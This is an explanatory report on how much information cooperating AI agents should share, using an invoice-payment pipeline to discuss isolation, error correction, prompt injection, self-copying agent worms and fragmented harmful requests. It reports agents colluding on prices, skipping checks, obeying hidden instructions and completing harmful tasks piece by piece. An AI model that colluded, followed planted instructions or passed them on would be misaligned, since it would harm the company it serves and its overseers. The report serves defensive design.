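# How much information should pass between cooperating AI agents for safety

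## How AI agents pass information, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, reading inputs, calling tools such as a web browser or a database, reading the results and taking further actions. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task, and someone has to decide what each agent may see of the others' work. An agent that sees little of that work cannot catch mistakes in it, and may lack the facts that would show a request to be harmful. Full access, however, exposes an agent to the others' errors and to any text that an attacker has slipped into the system.

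Developers split tasks between agents partly because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This text is called the model's context, and the quality of the model's work tends to fall as the context grows. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that a subordinate agent is useful mainly for what it keeps out of the main agent's context, more than for its speed. Splitting tasks also costs money. *Building multi-agent systems*, by Claude developer Anthropic, reports that multiple agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure model use) as a single agent needs for an equivalent task. It also describes teams whose agents lost context at every handoff.

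An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, hands parts to other agents and collects their results. *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins* describes one sold by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. A main Devin divides the work and assigns each piece to another Devin on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own terminal and browser. The main Devin then monitors progress, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. In a pipeline, which is simpler, the designer fixes the order of steps in advance, and each agent starts from the output of the one before.

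### Four topologies

A system of agents can be drawn as a set of dots, with an arrow wherever one agent's output can affect another. Each arrow is a link, and the pattern of arrows is the system's topology. If no arrows run between the workers, the topology is independent. Anthropic uses this topology when it scans open-source software for security holes, giving each agent its own body of code. In a chain, each agent has an arrow to the next. In a star, one central agent exchanges arrows with all the others, which reach each other only through it; the Devin team has this shape. In a mesh, every agent has an arrow to every other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes something close to a mesh, in which 45 agents hunted for software vulnerabilities and could all post to and read from one forum.

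As agents are added, the number of links grows much faster in a mesh than in a chain or a star. With *n* agents, a chain has *n* − 1 links, a star has 2(*n* − 1), and a mesh has *n*(*n* − 1). Six agents have 5 links in a chain, 10 in a star, and 30 in a mesh. Twelve agents have 11, 22, and 132, respectively.

### An invoice pipeline and its channels

A company might hand its incoming invoices to six agents. The Reader opens emails from outside the company. The Extractor turns each attached invoice into a record. The Matcher compares the record with the company's purchase orders, the Checker looks for signs of fraud, the Approver decides whether to pay, and the Payer moves the money. On the designer's diagram, the agents form a chain with five links.

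The diagram may leave out many channels. A channel is any route by which one agent's output can affect another, and messages are only the most visible kind. The six agents might also share a memory, a store of notes on suppliers that all of them read and write. O'Reilly's *Why multi-agent systems need memory engineering* argues that memory is the main problem, because agents exchange messages well enough but keep no shared record of what has happened, what is currently true and what they have already decided. Files are another channel. Ronacher (2025), in *Agent Design Is Still Hard*, calls a shared file store an important building block of an agent system, but warns that failures must be strictly isolated so that they don't derail the agent's loop.

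Tool outputs are easier to overlook. If the Extractor can add entries to the purchase-order database that the Matcher queries, the Extractor's output can reach the Matcher through what looks like an ordinary lookup. Information can also pass through inherited context. An agent that starts another may give it a copy of everything it has read so far, including material irrelevant to the new agent's job. Some experimental systems also let models exchange internal states, the long arrays of numbers that a model computes while processing text. These can carry more information than a written summary, but human reviewers can't read them.

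### An honest mistake

A German supplier sends an invoice for 1.250,00 euros, which in German notation means one thousand two hundred and fifty. The Extractor drops the punctuation and records 125,000 euros. The purchase order covers deliveries of up to 200,000 euros a year, so the Matcher finds nothing wrong.

Suppose first that all channels are open, so every agent can read the email, the invoice and the other agents' notes. The Checker finds a covering note about forty boxes of printer paper, compares it with a charge of 125,000 euros, goes back to the invoice and corrects the record. This is error correction, in which one agent notices and repairs another's mistake. Open channels make error correction possible but don't guarantee it. The Checker might instead accept the figure because the Matcher has left a note in the shared memory that the amount falls within the order.

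Now suppose the agents share almost no information. The Extractor still receives the invoice, which it needs to do its job, but every later agent gets only a form with five fields: supplier number, invoice number, amount, bank account and the result of the previous step. The amount is within the order, the account is correct, and no field mentions paper. The Checker passes the invoice, the Approver approves it and the Payer sends the supplier a hundred times what the company owes, even though all three did their jobs correctly with the information they had.

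The designer might respond by letting the Checker open the original invoice as well. This helps less than it might seem if the Checker runs on the same model as the Extractor and misreads the same notation. Two readers that each misread one invoice in a hundred, independently, will both misread the same invoice once in ten thousand. If they always misread the same invoices, the rate stays at one in a hundred and the second reading catches no errors. Correlated failure is when several agents fail on the same case more often than they would by chance. Open channels can cause it, when one agent copies another's figure, but so can a shared model without any channel. In one Anthropic trial, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave a branch of their code the same name.

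### A planted instruction

The next invoice comes from an attacker posing as a known supplier. It contains white text on a white background, with instructions for any automated system to change the supplier's bank account, mark the supplier as verified and copy the notice into the company's records. If an agent obeys, the attack is a prompt injection, in which an agent reads outside text as data but follows it as an instruction.

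With all channels open, the line enters the context of all six agents, and the attacker needs only one of them to comply. If each agent independently had a 5 per cent chance of complying, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. An agent that also obeys the last part of the instruction writes the notice into the shared memory, where it will still be when the agents process next week's invoices. But open channels also give the Checker its best view of the attack, since hidden text and a sudden change of bank account are the kind of evidence a fraud check looks for.

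With the channels nearly closed, only the Reader and the Extractor see the line. On the same assumption, the chance that one of them obeys falls to about 10 per cent, and neither can approve or pay anything. The form has no field that could carry the instruction further, but it does have one for the bank account. If the Extractor enters the attacker's number there, the Payer receives it as ordinary data. Narrow channels are therefore much better at blocking instructions than at blocking false data. The Checker could still catch the switch by looking up the account that the company paid last time, but the designer would have to open another channel for that.

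Agents can also work together against the company. Suppose the company scores both the Checker and the Approver on how many invoices they clear in a day. Over a free-text link, the two could agree to clear every invoice below 2,000 euros without checking it. That would be collusion, meaning some agents coordinating for an end that conflicts with the purpose the system was given. Cutting the link removes the easiest way to agree, but each agent may still observe the other's decisions and adjust to them. When Anthropic had agents compete as sellers of the same good, they agreed on minimum prices over a private channel by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

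### What "how much" measures

The question of how much information should pass between agents runs together three quantities that a designer can set separately.

How much information passes between agents depends partly on the number of links and how much each message can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice among eight reason codes carries three, and a page of free text carries thousands, enough for a careful explanation or an attacker's instructions. A system with fewer links can therefore pass more information. For example, a chain of six agents that each pass on their complete working history has only five links, but it carries far more information than a mesh of thirty links that each carry a single yes or no.

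The remaining quantity is how far the receiver trusts what arrives. The Checker can treat the same word, "matched", as an established fact, a claim to test or an order to let the invoice through. No single level of trust suits every link. In one Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, so believing everyone led to wrong choices. In a second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one, so dismissing what only one member reported also led to wrong choices. Lowering trust everywhere would help in the first case and hurt in the second. In the invoice pipeline, the Reader should give no authority to a stranger's email, while the Approver should take a fraud warning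 seriously even if only the Checker raises it.

### Isolation as the default

Isolating agents means removing or narrowing the channels between them, so that one cannot affect another or can do so only in set ways. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) make isolation the starting point of design. Their survey sorts attacks and defences by five boundaries: user and agent, agent and tool, an agent's decision and its execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment. They argue that failures with different names, such as prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning, often have the same structural cause, which is that material crosses a boundary and gains a standing it should not have.

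The planted invoice enters at the boundary with the environment, spreads across the boundary between agents once it reaches the shared memory, and causes harm at the boundary with execution, when the Payer sends the money. Jing and colleagues classify a failure by the earliest boundary it violates. Under that rule, the repair starts with the Reader, even though the loss appears at the Payer.

They give several reasons for building separation into a system's structure instead of prompting agents to be careful. Defending one interface does not secure the whole path. A defence can also fail when a later agent transforms the text. For example, a summary of the email may drop the label that marked it as coming from outside. Once a compromise has reached shared memory, it is also much harder to undo than in a single-agent system.

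Agents that are isolated in this sense can still communicate. Jing and colleagues give each interface a contract with four parts, written Γ = (T, A, C, S), for the trust, authority, capability and state that a transfer across it may have. A transfer violates isolation only if it exceeds the contract, and they state that crossing an interface is not unsafe in itself. The Checker may therefore read the supplier's email as evidence, but the email would violate isolation if it changed the Checker's rules. Their position is thus mostly about trust, and less about the number of links or the size of messages. They argue for it in a survey and do not measure how much error correction is lost through isolation. They count isolation between agents among the less systematically studied areas, and ask that future tests of cascading failures record how useful the system remains.

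### Shared context as the default

The best-known argument for the opposite default is *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a June 2025 essay by Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition. It rests on two principles, which *Context Engineering* (2025) reproduces. The first is that agents should share context, meaning full records of what each has done and not only individual messages. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

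In Yan's example, an orchestrator splits the job of copying the phone game Flappy Bird between two agents, giving one the background and the other the bird. The first builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Both have misunderstood the task, and the orchestrator has to combine their work. Passing the original request to both agents helps only in part, because each still makes dozens of small choices about style that the other never sees. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), the write-up of a session with Yan, compares the process to a game of telephone. In 2025, Yan advised using a single agent with one continuous context for most purposes.

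Yan has since narrowed the claim. In April 2026 Cognition (2026) announced a sequel, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. According to the short version on Cognition's blog, a limited class of systems now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". That is, several agents may read, review and advise, but only one makes changes. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction, observing that systems that mainly read are easier to build than systems that write.

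The revision still recommends sharing as much context as possible, with one exception. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), which summarises the sequel, Cognition has one agent write code and another review it without any of the writer's context. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58 per cent of them are severe. Cognition attributes this to the reviewer having a shorter context and having to reason backwards from the code, so that it questions choices the writer took from the user's instructions. The writer, which has the full history, then drops any findings that conflict with what the user asked for. The figures are not compared with results from a reviewer that shared the writer's context, so they do not show how much of the benefit is due to the separation. In Wroblewski's *Crazy Agent Scale* (2026), the engineer Clement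 Pang likewise observes that reviewers who never saw the discussion regularly spot an option the original agent had not considered. Pang also recommends giving agents a shared specification that they can all read and edit.

Cognition has also moved towards isolation in how it connects its agents. In *The Age of Async Agents*, a Latent Space podcast episode with Yan, Cognition says it let any Devin message any other and the result was chaotic. It found it most practical to have one Devin divide the work among others, each on its own machine and relatively isolated from the rest.

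All of this experience comes from software projects, where the usual failure is incoherent work and most of the text an agent reads comes from colleagues, so it is weak evidence about systems that take in mail from strangers. The survey by Jing and colleagues has the opposite bias, since it collects attacks and defences and includes little about the mistakes that well-informed agents catch. The choice of default determines whether a designer needs a reason to show the Checker the supplier's email or a reason to withhold it. For the invoice pipeline, with an open inbox at one end and a bank account at the other, isolation looks like the safer place to start, provided that somebody then asks what the Checker can no longer see.

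## Estimating what isolation costs

Isolation has two drawbacks. Mistakes go uncaught, as with the misread German invoice, and agents can fail to recognise harm because each sees only a fragment that looks innocent. Suppose a dishonest employee wants to pay a friend's company 36,000 euros for nothing, and payments above 10,000 euros need a manager's signature. The friend sends four invoices for 9,000 euros each. Each payment looks ordinary to an Approver that handles one invoice at a time, and only an agent that can see all four has a chance of spotting the pattern.

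### Mistakes that no other agent sees

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of organising the same work: a single agent, independent agents, a star, a mesh, and a hybrid that adds some links between the workers of a star. The current version covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one topology and one of six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every topology had the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so differences in success should come mainly from how the agents worked together. The table gives the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

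| Benchmark tasks | Independent agents | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Office work | −11% | −1.2% |
| Web research | −35% | +0.2% |
| Software repair | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The results range from +80.8 to −70.0 per cent, and much of that range comes from differences between the tasks. A financial question divides well because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an item in the game Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished in three turns. When an orchestrator instead split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, two of them had nothing useful to do.

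A designer can estimate the effect of isolation by comparing the two columns. Independent agents did worse than a star on five of the six benchmarks. On average, they succeeded on 37.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 46.3 per cent for a star, 47.7 per cent for a mesh and 46.6 per cent for a single agent. Working without communication therefore lowered a team's success rate by nine to eleven percentage points. However, a star took 27.7 reasoning turns per task, compared with 11.4 for independent agents.

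Part of the loss may come from the aggregator in the independent design, which joined the agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. Isolated agents' outputs can still be compared. For example, a company could have two Extractors read each invoice without seeing each other's work, and use a short program to hold any invoice on which their records differ. The program would flag every misreading that only one of them made. The nine to eleven points are the loss from isolation with no comparison afterwards, so a design that compares results should lose less.

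*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a blog post on an earlier version of the study with 180 configurations, reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. It described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. This can't mean that independent agents fail seventeen times as often as a single agent, although a reader could easily conclude that. A single agent already failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail less than twice as often.

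The current paper defines the figure differently. Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 and the 4.4 from execution traces, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did. The figures measure how much extra work arose from failures of coordination. For failed tasks, the paper uses a separate ratio:

task-level error amplification = (1 − *P*<sub>team</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>single</sub>)

Here *P* is the share of tasks solved. The paper puts this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. With the average success rates above, it is 63.0 / 53.4, or about 1.18, for independent agents and 53.7 / 53.4, or about 1.01, for a star. The trace-based figure also did not significantly predict success after accounting for other measures of coordination, such as efficiency. Multiplying the pipeline's error rate by 17.2 would overstate how much isolation increases errors many times over.

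The breakdown by type of error is more useful. Independent agents failed to use a fact established earlier in the task at a rate of 24.1 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent in a mesh and 8.3 per cent in a star. The rate of numerical errors, such as accumulated rounding or unit-conversion errors, was 23.2 per cent for independent agents and 18.3 per cent for both a mesh and a star. Communication helped more with missing context than with arithmetic. The misread invoice has elements of both, because the number was wrong and the later agents never saw the covering note.

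Most of the models in the study are now well behind the best available. As a check, Kim and colleagues ran three newer ones (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash) on the web-research benchmark. Independent agents scored between 35 and 40 per cent, and the better of star and mesh scored between 48 and 50 per cent. That leaves a gap of 10 to 13 points, which may narrow as models improve. The study's most robust finding is that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there is less room for improvement and coordination still adds overhead. By the same logic, a link that lets one agent check another helps less when the other rarely makes mistakes.

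### Harm that no agent recognises

A model that refuses a harmful request may still carry it out piece by piece. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues tested this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (ICML 2026). They gave a single agent and twelve multi-agent designs the same requests from a malicious user: 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, 160 requests for harmful code and 44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer. The designs differed only in the agents' roles (including which tools each could use), topology and memory. For each run, they recorded whether the system refused while planning, refused later, took some harmful action or completed the harmful task. They measured each design's usefulness on separate legitimate tasks. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024.

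On browser tasks, a single agent completed 10 per cent of the harmful requests. When an orchestrator split the work between two specialists, each with its own set of browser operations, the system completed 38 per cent. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 75 to 40 per cent. Success on legitimate tasks rose from 92.9 to 95.2 per cent, so the more dangerous design would have scored higher on an ordinary performance test.

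Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise to fragmentation. Each specialist receives an isolated instruction, the orchestrator divides the task without judging its safety, and no agent assesses the whole task. But the orchestrator received the complete request in every star design, and when it directed a single executor, the system refused 94 per cent of the requests while planning and completed only 5 per cent. Dividing the work among specialists therefore seems to have made the orchestrator less likely to refuse, so giving the specialists more context might reverse only part of the rise.

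On code tasks, adding specialists had the opposite effect. A single agent completed 9.4 per cent of the harmful requests. Every multi-agent design completed more, but the rate fell from 25.6 per cent with two specialists to 23.8 with three and 17.5 with four. The specialists also stopped many requests that the orchestrator had let through. With two specialists, refusals after the planning stage rose from 2.5 to 35.6 per cent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that overlap between specialists may have helped, since several of the code specialists could run Python, whereas the four browser specialists had one tool each.

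The ranking of topologies also changed between environments. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed, with four specialists in each multi-agent design.

| Harmful tasks | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Code | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| Desktop | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

In the browser mesh, each agent could see the full goal and refuse on its own, which may be why the mesh did so much better than the star. In the code chain, work passed from design to coding, review and testing. After the design stage, a harmful request probably looked like an ordinary specification to the later agents. The invoice pipeline also passes work through a sequence of stages. The desktop counts are too small to support a ranking, since the three multi-agent figures correspond to four, seven and six tasks out of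 44.

Shared memory, which let every agent read the full history of actions, observations and reasoning, did not reliably reduce harmful completions. On code tasks, the rate fell from 20.6 to 15.0 per cent in a mesh but rose from 17.5 to 23.8 per cent in a star. On desktop tasks, it rose from 13.6 to 18.2 per cent in a mesh and did not change in a star. On browser tasks, it rose by one or two percentage points in both. The paper treats the browser changes as no effect, while an online summary by Hagag, Anderson and colleagues describes them as modest increases. Shared history can expose a harmful pattern, but it can also give an agent the details it needs to finish a harmful task.

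Hagag and colleagues found that newer models rarely completed harmful browser or code tasks in any design. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the browser tasks and about 1 per cent of the code tasks. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL was more affected by the design, and its completion rate for harmful browser tasks rose from 9 to 40 per cent when two specialists shared the work. GPT-5.4 completed more of the harmful desktop tasks, 11.4 per cent alone and 15.9 per cent when an orchestrator delegated to one executor, though the difference between those rates is only two tasks. Completion rates also leave out partial harm. In a browser design where an orchestrator wrote a detailed plan for a single executor, GPT-5.4 took harmful actions without finishing the task in 25 per cent of runs, against 3 per cent when it worked alone.

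These experiments covered only users who ask for harm directly, and none of the designs included a dedicated monitor. Hagag and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why the effects differ so much between environments, and they advise developers to test each system in its own setting. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, likewise concludes that the same architecture may increase or reduce risk depending on the models, protocols and roles.

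### Evidence that no agent puts together

Sometimes every agent does its own part correctly, but the facts needed for the right decision are scattered among them. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks. Anthropic gave one such task to groups of four agents, in which the facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one of them, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. They all know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels ready, that East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release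 water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. The agents can rule out both the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill, only if they combine these four facts.

Across 15 models, groups of agents with the facts split among them were right 30.1 per cent of the time, even though all the agents could talk to each other. Single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time, so splitting the facts lowered accuracy by 50.6 percentage points.

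Tests with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks help separate the effect of isolation from that of poor discussion. Before exchanging messages, agents were right 0.8 per cent of the time. Free discussion raised this to 23.3 per cent, and giving every agent all the facts from the start raised it to 73.3 per cent. Isolation would therefore have lowered accuracy by about 23 points compared with the discussion that took place, and by more than 70 compared with full sharing.

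The agents could use the facts once they had them. On a set of 18 tasks, Li and colleagues required each agent to disclose everything it knew in its first message, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent. A lighter procedure raised it to 80.0 per cent. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the evidence and its remaining doubts before voting. Telling agents to share all their information raised accuracy to only 46.7 per cent on the three-task set. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although groups of different sizes worked on different tasks.

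People have similar trouble. In the same study, people in groups of four scored 12.5 per cent before a 15-minute chat and 38.5 per cent after it, while those who had all the facts scored 60.4 per cent before any discussion. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member knew.

The same failure appears as "information withholding" in MAST, a widely used 2025 taxonomy of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. An agent withholds information when it has something the others need and does not pass it on. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used MAST to assess small models before and after training them to collaborate. After training, agents were less likely to ignore their teammates or to go ahead without asking for clarification.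 But a model acting as judge found withholding in 18.5 per cent of conversations before training and 18.7 per cent after.

Withholding information is sometimes correct, because agents that act for different people may need to keep one person's information from another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures in such systems, therefore treats disclosing private information as the failure. All six agents in the invoice pipeline work for the same company, so most withholding among them is a loss.

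An open link can also make a decision worse. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged several rounds of messages. Most failures involved correcting errors or reaching a consensus, and many emerged after the agents first saw one another's answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. A fair estimate of a link's value must therefore subtract the correct decisions it spoils.

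### Measuring the cost on the invoice pipeline

The results above vary too much by task and model to apply directly to the invoice pipeline. A designer can get a better estimate of the effect of isolation by planting known mistakes in a copy of the pipeline and counting how many the agents catch with each link on and off. In the copy, the Payer uses a dummy account.

Some of the planted cases should be simple slips, such as a misplaced decimal point, a wrong supplier number or a duplicate invoice. The tester writes these into the Extractor's record instead of waiting for the Extractor to make them. Other cases should split the evidence between the Extractor and the Matcher. For example, the Extractor might have an invoice for cleaning a warehouse in August, while the Matcher has a purchase order with a note showing that the company left the warehouse in June. The test should also include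 fragmented frauds, such as the four invoices for 9,000 euros, and plenty of clean invoices to measure how often the agents raise false alarms.

Li and colleagues had a useful rule for screening generated tasks that split the evidence among agents. They kept a task only if agents with all the facts were right at least 80 per cent of the time and agents with only their own share were right at most 20 per cent. Without the first condition, a wrong answer might only mean that the model is too weak for the task. Without the second, a right answer might have nothing to do with communication between the agents.

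The tester must also define "off." The later agents always need the five-field form, or the pipeline stops, so a link that is off can still carry that form but nothing more. A link that is on also gives the receiver everything the sender has read and written, so the Reader's link to the Checker would carry the supplier's email. A catch is a correction or a stop made for the right reason before the Payer acts.

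Each case then runs twice, once with the link on and once with it off, while everything else stays the same. Let *b* be the number of mistakes that the pipeline catches only with the link on, and *c* the number that it catches only with the link off. With *n* planted mistakes,

cost of cutting the link = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error ≈ √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

Suppose the tester plants 100 mistakes and runs the pipeline on them twice, once with the link from the Reader to the Checker on and once with it off. The pipeline catches 31 of them only with the link on and 6 only with it off, so cutting the link loses a net 25 catches per 100 mistakes. The standard error is about 5.5, so the true figure probably lies between 14 and 36. In some of the 6, the Checker may have dropped a correct objection because of the email. Others may be chance, because a model's answers vary from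 run to run. Running the same setting twice shows how much results vary by chance alone.

Six agents have 30 possible links, and testing every combination would mean running the whole test set 2³⁰ times, which is over a billion. Testing one link at a time is feasible, but the result depends on whether the tester starts with every link open or every link closed. If the Checker can learn about the printer paper from either the Reader or the Extractor, then cutting one of those links from a fully open pipeline changes nothing, and both look useless. Adding each link alone to a fully closed pipeline shows that both are useful, but a single added link may achieve nothing when three agents each hold a piece of the evidence. Using both methods takes 62 runs of the test set: 30 with one link removed, 30 with one link added, one fully open and one fully closed.

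When the pipeline misses a mistake with the link on, the logs should show whether the relevant fact reached the receiver, whether the receiver mentioned it and whether it acted on it. If the Checker had the email and ignored it, opening more links is unlikely to help. Requiring each agent to state the relevant facts and one reason against paying might help more. The tester can also give all the material to a single agent to see roughly how many mistakes the current model can catch. The tester should repeat the test when the model changes, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 behaved differently in the same designs.

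Finally, the designer has to account for how often real mistakes occur. If the company processes 10,000 invoices a year and the Extractor misreads two in every thousand, there will be about 20 misreadings. Cutting the Reader's link to the Checker means 25 fewer catches per 100 mistakes, so about five more misreadings would get through each year. One might be a hundredfold overpayment and another a wrong reference number, so the tester should record the money at stake as well as the count. Whether preventing five such mistakes justifies keeping the link depends on what else could pass through it.

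## Estimating how far a planted instruction would spread

The Reader's link to the Checker would also carry any instruction that an attacker had hidden in a supplier's email. The attacker's target is the Payer, the only agent that can move money. The Payer never opens an email or an invoice, so the instruction can only reach it through other agents.

The Reader must first treat the hidden text as an order. If it only carries out the order, the damage is limited to what the Reader itself can do. The instruction spreads if the Reader also repeats it, for example in its summary of the email. The Extractor then receives the instruction from a fellow agent, which may make it look more legitimate than it did in a stranger's email. If the Extractor also obeys and repeats the instruction, it reaches the Matcher.

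The instruction can also stay in the shared supplier notes until the Payer looks up that supplier, perhaps weeks later, and mistakes the notes for company policy. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, divide this process into five steps: an agent encounters the instruction, writes it to a file, later reads the file, and passes the instruction to another agent, which repeats the sequence. They argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing, because a stored instruction has no effect until an agent that can act on it reads it.

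### Instructions that copy themselves

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration of malicious instructions spreading between agents, using small pipelines built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page that contained the instruction, and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote. Only some of the instructions made agents copy them onwards. When agents saw only part of the message history, these self-copying instructions spread further than the others, which had difficulty spreading past two agents. In one attack, three agents with different tools together found private data and sent it out of the system.

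Self-copying attacks were about 20 per cent less successful when agents saw only partial histories than when every agent could read everything. The gain is modest because the instruction can still pass from agent to agent through a chain of partial histories. Once compromised, GPT-4o was the more dangerous of the two models because it copied instructions more accurately and carried them out more reliably.

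Lee and Tiwari then simulated towns of up to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the instruction reached all 50 in about 11 rounds, but only when it also got agents to rate it as an important memory. Otherwise it died out after three rounds because other memories displaced it. The paper's results cover only two old models from one developer, simple pipelines and handwritten attacks.

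### Agent worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Researchers now also use the word for instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested one on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents that keep files and exchange messages. They ran 2,250 trials on five models. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the instruction in its own configuration, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. The success rate was 63 per cent overall, and ranged from 40 per cent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with MiniMax-M2.5.

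A further test traced chains of infection for up to five hops, each hop being a passage from one agent to the next. Each further hop succeeded 86 to 96 per cent of the time when a fixed web page or add-on carried the instruction. The rate fell to 74 per cent when each agent had to write the instruction out again, because rewriting weakened it. Once saved, the instruction was still there after five restarts in all 90 tests. Some agents refused to run the harmful command but passed it on anyway, so a monitor that looks only for harmful actions would miss these agents.

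These rates are probably too high for a pipeline in which each agent receives only one message. The attacking agent had up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns, and success rates on the first attempt ranged from 22 to 62 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also project that nearly all of 40,000 agents would be infected, but this assumes that every agent meets five others in each cycle and that all agents are equally easy to infect.

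Zha and Wang studied worms that spread through files which agents reload on a schedule. In three agent frameworks, an instruction travelled three hops with no human involvement after the first message, and it also crossed from one framework to another. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in every reported test. In one framework, the instruction persisted but did not spread when messaging was switched off, and spread but did not persist when file writing was switched off. Stopping both required removing both permissions, which also prevented the agents from doing their ordinary work. Zha and Wang withhold the frameworks' names and the details of the attacks while the developers prepare fixes, and they give no trial counts for the 100 per cent compliance rates. The results show that such worms are possible but provide little evidence of how often they would succeed.

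Agents can infect one another with a planted instruction even when nobody has connected them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study from the University of Cambridge and other institutions, simulated assistants that belonged to different people, kept private memories and never exchanged messages. The assistants were linked only by documents their owners passed around. The study planted an instruction in one document and ran 36 simulated workflows twice on each of four models. The chance that a chain of infection continued for at least one more hop was 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

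Those figures describe whole chains, which can continue through any of several readers, so they overstate the risk at a single link. An uninfected assistant that opened a document met the instruction only 18 to 55 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but when it did, it adopted the instruction 69 to 100 per cent of the time. The spread was also uneven. In larger simulations with 30 assistants, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth caused 69 per cent of transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run.

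The workflows were synthetic, and the main attack worked only because the assistants could contact an outside server. The attack was also expensive to develop against stronger models. The researchers needed 4,002 runs to find a version that spread on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. However, self-copying instructions can also arise without a researcher designing them. As *Share-Borne AI Virus* notes, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that some had emerged while it was training its models against attacks, with no effect outside simulated tools.

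### Shared prompts and inherited context

In some systems, an instruction planted in one agent's input can affect another agent without any message passing between the two. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studies a planner that controls several simulated household robots through a single call to GPT-4o-mini. The prompt lists every robot's observations in a fixed order, and the model returns one action for each robot. While the robots were putting food in a fridge, the researchers planted text in one robot's observations to make the team break a mug and an egg.

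With two robots, text planted in the first robot's observations led the second to take part in the attack in all five runs, but text planted in the second robot's observations never affected the first. With three robots, text planted in the first robot's observations affected each of the others in three of five runs, and text planted in the last robot's observations affected neither of the others. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that the model had already chosen the first robot's action when it reached text further down the prompt. That explanation is doubtful, because a model receives the whole prompt before it writes anything. In 13 of 30 multi-robot attack runs, the robots achieved the attacker's goal and also finished their assigned task, so checking only whether they finished the task would have missed the attack.

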